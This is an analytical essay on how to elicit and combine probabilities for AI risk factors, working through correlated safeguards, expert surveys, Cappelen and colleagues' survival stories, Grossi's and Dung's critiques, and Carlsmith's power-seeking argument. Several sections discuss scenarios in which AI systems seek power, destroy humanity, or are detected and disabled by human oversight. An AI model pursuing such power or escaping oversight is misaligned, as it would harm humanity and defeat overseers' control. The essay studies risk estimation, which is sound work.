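The overlap can't be larger than 0.36, because both safeguards can't work more often than oversight does. It could be as small as zero, because 0.46 and 0.36 add up to less than 1 and so leave room for the two never to coincide. (If they added up to more than 1, the excess would have to overlap.) So the chance that at least one works lies between 0.82 − 0.36, which is 0.46, and 0.82. In general,

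larger of P(A) and P(O) ≤ P(A or O) ≤ P(A) + P(O), or 1 if that sum is more than 1.

Mathematicians name these limits after George Boole and Maurice Fréchet. This forecaster thinks that one working safeguard is enough for a good outcome. At the lower limit, oversight works only where alignment also works, so it doesn't raise the chance of a good outcome. At the upper limit, the two never both work, so that chance is the sum of their separate chances. The same pair of answers is therefore compatible with a chance as low as 46% or as high as 82%.

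The usual way to fill the gap is to assume that the factors are independent. As the first section showed, that is too optimistic here, giving 0.654 instead of the true 0.616. But if a good outcome needed both safeguards, assuming independence would be too pessimistic, giving 0.46 × 0.36, or 0.166, instead of the true 0.204. So when factors tend to occur together, assuming independence makes the future look too safe if any one factor is enough, and too dangerous if all of them are needed.

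People who know about the error sometimes see it in forecasts that don't contain it. The forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. That is legitimate, but a commenter objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, and that cheap running costs for AI and a huge expansion of chip and power production are strongly correlated. The objection would be right if the probabilities had come from separate yes/no questions.

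A single extra question about the pair replaces the assumption of independence with the forecaster's own belief. Any of these would do:

| Extra question | Answer | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that both will work? | 20% | 0.82 − 0.204 = 0.616 |
| If alignment works, how likely is it that oversight works too? | 44% | 0.82 − 0.46 × 0.443 = 0.616 |
| If alignment fails, how likely is it that oversight works? | 29% | 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.289 = 0.616 |

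An error of ten percentage points in the forecaster's answer moves the result by ten points when the question asks about both, but by only about five when it is one of the two questions that begin with "if", because each of those concerns only around half of the futures. I expect most askers to prefer one of those two for that reason alone.

With three factors, the range of possible answers is wider. Based on the three separate forecasts alone, the chance that at least one factor holds could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. Asking how likely both factors in each pair are to hold narrows this to between 62% and 70%, but only a question about all three at once would find the true figure, 66%. Ten factors make 45 pairs, which is too many for most questionnaires, so the asker should choose the pairs in which one factor might substitute for the other.

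### Twenty-four risks and no joint probability

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For each risk, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm up to the end of 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

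If organizations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, so the chances for those 18 alone add up to at least 180%. "Dangerous capabilities" was highest at 21.5%, and "weapons and cyberattacks" was next at 21.0%. The two overlap, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, looks more like a shared cause than a separate danger, since its definition includes a race making developers more likely to release unsafe systems.

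The experts' separate ratings don't determine how likely they thought at least one catastrophe was. If the 18 risks were independent, the probability would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Without that assumption, the limits derived above allow anything from 21.5% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading their results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Even those limits are approximate, because experts rated only the risks in their own field. The averages therefore come from different groups and needn't be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs would be.

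The survey also has a question about safeguards as a group. Experts answered a second time, assuming that organizations and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for both dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and competitive dynamics (to 7%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of these efforts short to avoid anchoring experts on particular numbers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. The answers indicate how much experts expect safeguards to help overall, but finding out which safeguards would help requires a question about each one.

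### Bensinger's two questions

The best evidence on how people understand causal wording in this format comes from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), which reports a small survey with two questions. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been "as a result of" humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety. He also asked how likely this was "as a result of" AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

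| Loss of value as a result of | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | about 40% | 30% |

The two answers shouldn't be added together, because they can cover the same disaster. For example, a lack of research may be the reason AI systems don't do what people want. One respondent's answers of 98% and 96% are therefore consistent, even though they total 194%. In the running example, the overlap is complete, because the bad outcomes, which have a probability of 38%, happen only when both safeguards fail. The forecaster should therefore give 38% to "a bad outcome as a result of alignment failing" and 38% to "a bad outcome as a result of oversight failing", although the total is twice the chance of a bad outcome. For Bensinger's respondents, the average chance of a loss from at least one of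 the two causes was somewhere between about 40% and 70%.

To make the research question precise, Bensinger told respondents in a note to compare the actual future with one in which civilization made a huge effort on technical safety but was otherwise as similar as possible. For example, they could imagine that a technology that changed nothing else let ten thousand top researchers work for the equivalent of 200 years before AI became as capable as people. This is a but-for question that spells out the alternative, which most surveys don't do.

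Respondents still read the question in different ways. Several couldn't hold the rest of the world fixed. One, who answered 25% and 30%, reasoned that a civilization willing to do so much research first must be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this willingness would itself remove most of the risk. Another thought that a world with so much technical work would also put far more effort into governance and ethics, and didn't know how to account for this. They were treating the research effort as evidence about the kind of world they were in, but Bensinger wanted them to imagine changing only the research. A third respondent gave the research question the higher number (10% against 5%) because such a massive effort might also prevent disasters caused by poor coordination, perhaps even a nuclear war.

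Respondents also disagreed about what counted as research. One included cases in which researchers found a solution but others failed to apply it, and answered 68%. Another assumed work on deployment was excluded, and answered 20%. A third said the answer depended on whether the researchers would build the AI system themselves or hand a blueprint to someone else, who might ignore it. This person assumed a blueprint and answered 15%, but would otherwise have said about 30%.

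Answers to the question about deployers' intentions could change even more depending on how it was read. One person gave 50% but worried that this included "somewhat vacuous" cases, such as a future that falls short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. On the most plausible narrow reading, the same person would have said about 15%. Another gave 56%, or 38% if the question was taken literally, because a deployer's intentions might be bad for the world and a disobedient system might then do good.

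The averages are weak evidence about the field because they come from only 44 respondents, with a response rate of 38%, and are five years old. The comments remain more useful because they show that some answers doubled or halved depending on how respondents read the question, even though these people had thought about AI risk professionally and had a page of clarifications. A general panel answering "will this factor have contributed?" without such notes would probably do worse. The asker can at least find out how much worse by adding a comment box, as Bensinger did, and asking people what they compared the actual outcome with.

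### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

Larger and more recent panels have asked separate questions about several overlapping matters, but not about what would explain a good outcome.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts considered seven weaknesses of AI systems. For each one, they forecast what percentage of the panel would agree at the end of 2030 that it was a serious limitation.

| Weakness | Median expert forecast |
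|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what it doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% |
| Generalizing to new situations | 50% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% |
| Hallucination | 35% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% |
| Collaboration between systems | 30% |
| Long-term memory | 20% |

The medians total 270%. Because they are shares of people, treating them as a single forecast implies that the average panelist would name between two and three serious limitations. The figures don't show whether the same panelists would name all of them. Some of the written reasons suggest they might, since experts who expected the limitations to last often called them "intrinsically interlinked" and thought that overcoming them would take entirely new designs. If the limitations are linked, a single breakthrough could remove several at once, and a calculation that treated them as separate obstacles would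 be badly wrong.

Like LEAP's question about the pace of progress, this one asks respondents to predict what panelists will say, not what will be true. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that respondents had probably misread the question about progress, which was long and complex and didn't remind them what they were forecasting. As a remedy, titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored later. This would also suit questions about factors, since it separates people's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about their fellow panelists.

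The May and June 2026 wave came closer to asking about causes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI and, separately, the chance of one from any cause. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts for 2100 were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause. The institute then divided each expert's AI forecast by their any-cause forecast to get the share of the risk they attributed to AI. The median share was 67% assuming rapid progress and about 30% assuming slow progress.

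Other causes account for the remaining 33% only if no catastrophe is caused by both AI and something else. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, but those who gave it a low share rejected this. If the institute had also asked about catastrophes caused by war, a war that began over AI could have counted toward both shares, and they might have added up to more than 100%.

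That wave also included forecasts about slower development and oversight. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But the wave included no forecast of catastrophe given such a restriction, so we can't tell whether the experts thought it would help.

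The next wave covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts of what people might gain, such as longer lives and greater wealth, but no expert panel seems to have published separate probabilities for what would have caused a good outcome.

### A market on what will have contributed

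The closest example is a play-money market on Manifold, *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?* Its creator let traders submit answers and left the prices unlinked, so they didn't have to sum to 100%. The answers included worldwide coordination to slow AI down, restricted access to the most powerful models, and "Eliezer Yudkowsky".

The creator asked for one thing per answer, with as few assumptions as possible, which is good advice for any yes/no question about a factor. Not everyone followed it. One answer was that smaller disasters turn governments and the public against AI, which delays superintelligence long enough for alignment to be solved. A forecaster who believes in the delay but not in the disasters can't use that answer to express their view. Other answers were nested. "Humanity is unable to create a superintelligence before 2060, despite generally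 trying" can be true only if "Superintelligent AI is not developed by 2060" is also true. Such a pair would cause trouble on a list of mutually exclusive answers, but it does no harm when each answer has a separate price. If the question is whether each condition *held*, the pair also provides a check, since the narrower answer should never have the higher price.

The market was conditional on humanity having avoided doom, but some traders seem to have forgotten this. One objected that there was no way superintelligence within 40 years *and* a solution to alignment could have a 30% chance. That is a reasonable objection if the question is how likely both are to happen, but a solution to alignment is more likely given that humanity has avoided doom. In the running example, the chance that alignment works and the outcome is good is 46%, and the chance that alignment worked given a good outcome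 is 75%.

Because few people will tie up even play money until 2060, the market's creator planned to close it after about a week, cancel every trade, and restore the positions if humanity survives. Experts would then grade each answer from 0 to 100% for its "general quality", relative to the other answers. A trader who took these rules seriously would have been forecasting a grade, not the probability that a factor contributed. Relative grading also brings back some of the competition between answers that the unlinked prices had removed. Every answer resolved as N/A, as planned, and the creator wasn't sure that the experiment had produced much insight. One trader had already noticed that unless humanity avoids doom only narrowly, it will be hard to tell which factor mattered most, a problem that no grading scheme would fix.

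## Asking about safeguards in sequence

With two safeguards, one extra question was enough to find the chance of a good outcome: how likely is oversight to work if alignment fails? The same kind of question works for any number of safeguards. The asker puts them in order and asks how likely the first is to fail, then how likely each later one is to fail if all those before it have failed. Multiplying the answers gives the chance that all the safeguards fail. Four safeguards need four answers, whereas a combination table would need 16 rows.

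### What the order changes

In the running example, alignment fails with probability 0.54. If it does, oversight fails with probability 0.711, so the chance of a bad outcome is 0.54 × 0.711, or 0.384. A forecaster who answers the second question with oversight's overall chance of failure, 0.64, would get the first section's mistaken 0.346 again. Someone reading quickly can easily do this, because the words "if alignment has failed" look like a formality.

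Asking about oversight first changes both answers but not their product. Oversight fails with probability 0.64, and if it fails, alignment fails with probability 0.6, so the probability that both fail is again 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.384. The order does change how much each safeguard seems to contribute.

| Order | First safeguard works | First fails, second works | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, then oversight | 0.460 | 0.156 | 0.384 |
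| Oversight, then alignment | 0.360 | 0.256 | 0.384 |

Alignment gets 75% of the good outcomes in the first order and 42% in the second. An exclusive list with the same priority order would give the same shares, because a sequence goes through that order one step at a time. The first safeguard's share is the chance that it held, given a good outcome. The last safeguard's share is its but-for share, because it covers the futures in which that safeguard worked and everything else failed. With three or more safeguards, the shares of those in the middle measure neither of these. To get every but-for share, the asker has to repeat the sequence with a different safeguard last each time.

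The multiplication also assumes that any single success is enough for a good outcome. Slower development is not enough, because in 4.8% of the example's futures development slows and the outcome is still bad. Putting it first in the sequence would leave out those futures and give a 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 chance of a bad outcome. A factor that only improves the odds belongs in a combination table or a conditional tree, like those the Forecasting Research Institute has built.

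### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues used this method to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. They begin with an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their four routes to survival makes one premise false. They consider a period of a few thousand years, which makes every route harder.

- *Technical plateau* (the scientific barriers): Cappelen and colleagues doubt that these will hold, because AI systems may learn to improve AI systems, and because millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and the economy could be dangerous enough. Obstacles such as a shortage of training data seem to them more likely to last for decades than for millennia.
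- *Cultural plateau* (the ban): competing countries and companies would all have to stop. Accidents might persuade them, as nuclear accidents held back the building of reactors, but cars kill over a million people a year without provoking a ban.
- *Alignment* (harmless goals): indifference to people would be enough. Even indifferent systems would compete with people for resources, though, and if one of them simply left for space, companies would go back to work on a system they could use.
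- *Oversight* (detecting and disabling hostile systems): every detector and off switch can fail, and small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1% a year, independent from one year to the next, leaves only a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

The last figure is an illustration that assumes the years are independent. If a method of oversight had already worked for a century, that would be some evidence that it was sound, so the estimated yearly risk should fall.

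Cappelen and colleagues make the four stories exclusive by definition. Alignment counts only if both plateaus have failed, and oversight only if alignment has failed too. They compare this to four biased coins. Humanity tosses them in turn and survives at the first head, so only four tails in a row mean destruction. The chance of destruction is then

P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

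They work this out for five imaginary people. The first four rows give the chance that each layer *succeeds* if the layers above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
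| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| *Humanity is destroyed* | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 |

Cappelen and colleagues first conclude that ordinary disagreements about single layers compound into enormous disagreements about the total. This is right, but they overstate it when they write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio of the pessimist's estimate of destruction to the optimist's. Their estimates of survival are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three. The paper also makes a mistake about someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. It puts the resulting chance of destruction between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or 32%.

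Their second conclusion is that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must also give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the risk to 5% or less. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a strong commitment. However, two layers with a 50% chance each provide 75% together, and giving each of the four layers a 53% chance puts the risk below 5%. Whether that is overconfident depends on how much the later estimates should drop once the earlier layers have failed.

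The table is easy to misread as a ranking of explanations. The moderate optimist gives every layer the same 50%, but of the futures in which humanity survives, 53% count under technical plateau, 27% under cultural plateau, 13% under alignment and 7% under oversight. Oversight's share is an eighth of technical plateau's only because oversight comes last. The order is hard to change because nobody can align a powerful system that doesn't exist. Cappelen and colleagues mention a weaker definition of the alignment story, in which powerful systems would be easy to align if anyone built them. With that definition, the asker could put alignment first.

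Halving the chance that any one layer fails halves the chance of destruction, so a dispute about one layer matters as much as a dispute about any other. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the reasons for doubting alignment. Svarc points out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. An AI system might likewise want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. In a response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed, and that their arguments need only lower its chances somewhat. They add that countries restrain one another through deterrence, which works only between roughly comparable powers.

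### Layers that fail together

The formula works even when the layers depend on one another, but only if the forecaster updates on each failure. A forecaster might think the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. Averaging their answers layer by layer gives 50% four times, and so a 6.25% chance of destruction. The correct figure is 33%, the average of their two totals. If the technical plateau failed, that would be evidence for the pessimist's view, so the remaining layers would look weaker. The correct chances of success for the four layers are 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%, each assuming the earlier layers failed. Anyone who gives the moderate optimist's answers because they are uncertain between two such views understates the risk by a factor of five.

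Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues from a different kind of dependence that 6.25% is too low. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, and that works only if the other AI is aligned. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't. The first kind works whenever alignment does and never works otherwise. Being indifferent between the two kinds, Grossi gives each half of oversight's successes, concludes that the chance of oversight after alignment fails is 25% and not 50%, and gets

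0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of one half.

A more serious problem with the argument is that Cappelen and colleagues' 50% is already the chance that oversight works *if alignment has failed*. Anyone who gave that answer carefully has already left out the methods that need aligned AI, so halving the answer counts the loss of those methods twice.

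Grossi's assumptions are also inconsistent. If the first kind of oversight works exactly when alignment does, it works in 50% of the futures in which both plateaus have failed. If that is only half of oversight's successes, oversight must work in 100% of the futures in which both plateaus have failed, and the chance of destruction is zero. The table shows which beliefs would be consistent if alignment stays at 50% and, as Grossi assumes, oversight always works when alignment does.

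| Chance that oversight works at all | Share of its successes that rely on aligned AI | Chance that it works after alignment fails | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 67% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 62.5% | 80% | 25% | 9.375% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

Grossi's 9.375% is a possible answer for a forecaster who expects 80% of oversight's successes to rely on aligned AI, but it doesn't follow from indifference.

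Grossi then counts a ban on research as a crude method of oversight, since it also stops dangerous systems. That makes three kinds of oversight, only one of which can still work once the ban and alignment have failed. The chance that oversight works falls to a third of 50%, and the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%. The same objection applies, and the result now depends on how many kinds of oversight we count. With ten kinds, nine of them dependent on earlier layers, the chance of destruction would be 11.9%. Grossi acknowledges that it is controversial to give equal probability to whatever options one happens to list.

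Still, Grossi is right that some respondents to a questionnaire will think of oversight in general, including help from aligned AI systems, and will answer 50% without noticing that the question rules out that help. The asker can remind them: "Suppose that attempts to align powerful AI systems have failed, so overseers can't trust those systems to help. How likely is it that people will detect and disable the dangerous ones?"

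### Attempts that make things worse

Grossi's other objection, that a failed attempt at one safeguard may weaken the next, is harder to answer. Suppose an alarming accident leads to a campaign for a ban, and AI research loses its funding. A powerful system arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people's methods for controlling it are out of date. Grossi compares this to nuclear power, where disasters may have slowed the development of safer reactors and left old ones running. A system that learned that people had tried to prevent its existence might also regard them as a threat, which would make alignment harder.

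No measurements support these stories, and the effect could be the opposite. In the running example, slower development raises the chance that oversight works from 20% to 60%, so a campaign that failed to win a ban but slowed development might do a lot of good.

Forecasters can account for either effect when they answer the questions in sequence. "The cultural plateau fails" covers futures where people tried for a ban and futures where nobody did, so the next answer is an average over both. A policymaker deciding whether to try needs the two cases separately. Suppose alignment and oversight both fail 30% of the time if nobody tries for a ban, and 40% of the time after a failed attempt. An attempt with a one-in-five chance of success then leads to destruction with probability 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, which is worse than not trying. The attempt would need more than a 25% chance of success to reduce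 the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in a footnote that the chance of doom given a particular strategy may be the more relevant number for decisions. Their reply discusses several other commentaries but not Grossi's.

Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), doubts that one successful safeguard is always enough. Some risks build up gradually, like the fragile links between banks before a financial crisis. Even after AI reached a technical plateau, many systems of modest ability, spread through government, business and the military, could weaken institutions until a shock brought them down.

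Cappelen and colleagues answer that weak systems that caused human extinction over hundreds of years would not count as a technical plateau, because they would have proved powerful enough to destroy humanity. This makes the formula correct again, but makes a technical plateau less likely than its name suggests. A respondent who takes the term to mean "AI stops improving" would give too high a probability, so the questionnaire should state that a layer succeeds only if it removes the danger for good.

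### Survival stories that nobody listed

If the list of survival stories is incomplete, some futures counted as destruction in the calculation will turn out well. The philosopher Leonard Dung therefore argues that a product of this kind is an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe. One missing story is a *multipolar* world, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and most may be misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Dung compares this to the reason no single person has yet destroyed humanity.

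Cappelen and colleagues originally treated the multipolar world as a limiting case of oversight, along with rescue by God or aliens. But oversight as they define it means that *people* detect and disable dangerous systems. In their reply, they accept the multipolar world as a fifth survival story and offer a simple model of it, in which superintelligent systems turn out aligned with probability *p*. If there is only one such system, humanity survives with probability *p*. If there are many, a fraction *p* of them will be aligned. If they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones will get about that fraction of all resources, and humanity will survive. This result would not hold if the systems fought, if the aligned ones were weaker than the rest, or if a single hostile system could destroy humanity despite the others.

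Cappelen and colleagues suggest a catch-all layer as an extension to cover missing stories. Grossi shows how unstable the result would be. Giving "other survival stories" a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.1%. If the forecaster then thinks of four such stories and gives each 50%, the total falls to 0.39%. Dung objects that a catch-all makes the list logically complete but gives the forecaster nothing to estimate from. A scenario affects the number only if the forecaster has thought about it, so merely widening the definition of oversight to include multipolar worlds would not change the number.

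Cappelen and colleagues accept "in principle" that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare the task to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

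The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have seen friends miss parties but have never seen a species survive advanced AI. Even experienced mechanics, given a short fault tree for cars, assigned the catch-all category only half the probability it should have had. A small omission would matter for the moderate optimist. If unlisted stories have a 20% chance of saving humanity once the four listed ones have failed, the optimist's chance of destruction falls from 6.25% to 5%, the figure that Cappelen and colleagues offer as a minimum. For the pessimist, the same correction lowers the chance only from 66% to 52%.

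### Carlsmith's argument and the lower bound

Dung pairs the upper bound with a lower one. An argument that covers only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe understates the total risk. A forecaster can add up the probabilities of several such routes, as long as each one excludes the routes already counted.

Someone can also try to make the list of disasters complete. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) attempts this for futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. It divides them into five routes by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one. Humanity has to avoid all five. A complete set of headings doesn't guarantee a complete estimate, because the forecaster can still overlook scenarios within each heading, as with a catch-all.

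Carlsmith's six conditional claims, the best-known stage-by-stage argument for catastrophe, have the same form as a survival sequence because each claim, if false, is a way to avoid catastrophe and so a possible explanation for a good outcome. The last column below excludes futures in which nobody can build the systems by 2070.

| Claim, in brief | Probability | If it is the first to be false, its share of good outcomes once the systems are feasible |
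|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | – |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 22% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 52% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 12% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 14% |
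| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.5% |

The shares sum to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. On these numbers, the most likely explanation for a good outcome is that safe systems weren't so much harder to build than unsafe ones. The shares depend on the order of the claims. For example, a future in which safe systems were easy to build and people would also have contained the unsafe ones counts only under claim 3.

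Carlsmith treated the product, about 5%, as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false, and would have added "a percentage point or two" for such cases. To check whether the number of steps was affecting the answer, Carlsmith also restated the argument with fewer claims and in terms of things going well. The numbers date from 2021, when a 65% chance of such systems by 2070 seemed reasonable, and that figure now looks much too low. Reviewers who put their own probabilities on the claims reached totals from far below 1% to more than 50%. Six steps can easily produce such a range, since six answers of 20% multiply to 0.006% and six of 90% to 53%.

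Some forecasters have tried to represent their uncertainty about each step as a range. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a forecasting contest, and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true even if the overall probability of catastrophe is considerably higher. For example, the person torn between the strong optimist and the pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is only 0.01%, but should still put the probability of destruction at 33%.

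### Using one bound to check the other

Suppose two groups of forecasters hold the beliefs in the running example. One group lists ways to succeed but thinks only of alignment, so it puts the chance of a bad outcome at 54% or less. The other lists ways to fail but thinks only of a race in which development stays fast and both safeguards fail, so it puts the chance at 33.6% or more. The true figure, 38.4%, lies between the two. The first group's upper bound falls to this figure if it adds oversight to its list, and the second group's lower bound rises by 4.8 points to the same figure if it adds the cases in which development slows and both safeguards still fail.

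Dung also proposes checking the two bounds against each other, since at least one must be wrong if the lower bound is above the upper bound. This would catch the most common error in a sequence, which is forgetting that the safeguards tend to fail together. If the first group made this error, it would report an upper bound of 34.6%, below the second group's completed lower bound of 38.4%.

The upper bound is less reliable than the lower bound. Both allow for missing stories but not for wrong answers, and people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100% (part of the multiple-stage fallacy). In a list of steps towards catastrophe, this reluctance makes the product too low, but a lower bound that is too low is still valid. In a list of safeguards, a forecaster may need to say that oversight has a 90% chance of failing once every other safeguard has failed. If they say 70% instead, the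 product is again too low and may no longer be an upper bound.

The published figures give a rough example of the test. Carlsmith counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and come from AI systems seeking power. Cappelen and colleagues allow thousands of years and include other causes, such as terrorists misusing AI. Apart from small differences in what counts as a catastrophe, their figure should therefore be at least as high as his. Someone could consistently accept the moderate optimist's 6.25% together with Carlsmith's original 5%, but not with his later figure of more than 10%.

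## Building a conditional tree or a full table of combinations

A sequence of safeguards covers only the path on which every earlier safeguard has failed. A conditional tree also covers the other paths, so it can include factors such as slower development.

The asker starts with the final question and takes down the forecaster's overall probability for it, P(U), where U stands for the "ultimate" outcome. The forecaster then suggests earlier events that would change this probability and chooses one of them, c. They say how likely c is, P(c), and how likely the final outcome would be if c happened, P(U given c). These three answers fix a fourth:

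P(U given not c) = [P(U) − P(U given c) × P(c)] / [1 − P(c)].

In the running example, U is the good outcome and c is a slowdown. The forecaster answers P(U) = 0.616, P(c) = 0.4 and P(U | c) = 0.88, so the chance of a good outcome without a slowdown is (0.616 − 0.4 × 0.88) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.44.

Some answers make the fourth number impossible. It comes out negative unless

P(U) ≥ P(U given c) × P(c).

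A forecaster who puts a risk at 1% can't also say that an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 10%, because that event alone would contribute 2%. The event could raise the risk to 5% at most. The implied chance of the outcome without the event can also come out above 100%, which is the more likely mistake when the outcome is probable. Suppose a forecaster gives a good outcome a 90% chance, thinks an all-out race is 40% likely, and thinks a race would cut the chance of a good outcome to 70%. Without a race, that chance would have to be 103%. A questionnaire about good outcomes should therefore apply the same test to the bad outcome. In this example, a race alone would contribute 12% (30% × 40%) to the chance of a bad outcome, which the forecaster put at 10%.

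To add a second layer, the asker poses the next question twice, such as how likely alignment is to work if development slows and how likely it is if development doesn't slow. Three layers produce eight branches, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives one row of the combination table, such as 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168. A full tree and a full table hold the same information, but the tree is easier to fill in because forecasters judge one event at a time, given the earlier ones, instead of estimating the probability of a whole combination at once.

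The forecasting site Metaculus offers a tree with a single event, which it calls a conditional pair. Users answer "If development slows, will the outcome be good?" and "If development does not slow, will the outcome be good?", and the site later annuls the question whose condition turned out false. The two answers and a forecast of the slowdown together imply an overall probability of a good outcome. If users give a very different probability when asked directly, at least one of the forecasts is inaccurate.

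### How much an answer would teach

Nobody has time to build a tree out of every event that might matter. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, chose among events by their *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer to an earlier question. The formula is

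VOI = P(c) × D[P(U given c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U given not c), P(U)].

D measures how far a new probability *q* lies from an old one *p*:

D[q, p] = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

The most informative question possible would reveal the final outcome. Its value is the entropy of that outcome, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where *p* now stands for P(U). Dividing an event's value by this maximum gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that learning whether the event happens is expected to remove.

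In the running example, using base-2 logarithms, D is 0.251 if development slows and 0.091 if it does not. The value of information is 0.4 × 0.251 + 0.6 × 0.091 = 0.155. The maximum is 0.961, so learning whether development slowed would remove about 16% of the uncertainty about a good outcome. Learning whether alignment worked would remove 51%, and learning whether oversight worked would remove 35%.

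The value of a question depends on what the forecaster already knows. Once they know whether alignment worked, learning whether oversight worked removes the remaining 49% of the uncertainty, which is more than it would have removed by itself. If they know about both safeguards, learning about the slowdown removes nothing.

The value of information can help an asker decide what to watch, but none of these figures measures how much a factor contributes to the good outcome. The signing ceremony that accompanies every slowdown and has no effect would score 16%, the same as the slowdown itself. A factor that the forecaster is certain will hold scores zero, even if a good outcome is impossible without it.

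### Interviews, questions and ratings

McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. Interviewees needed about ten minutes to learn what a tree was. They gave their probability of extinction, then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event, made it more concrete, and said how likely extinction would be if it happened. They repeated this for two later dates. The interviewers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

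The researchers recorded what went wrong, which is useful to anyone repeating the exercise. They should also have asked for the probability of each event, and they let people drift towards dramatic but unlikely events. They started with dates that were too late for people who expect AI to advance quickly, so some interviews produced less useful material.

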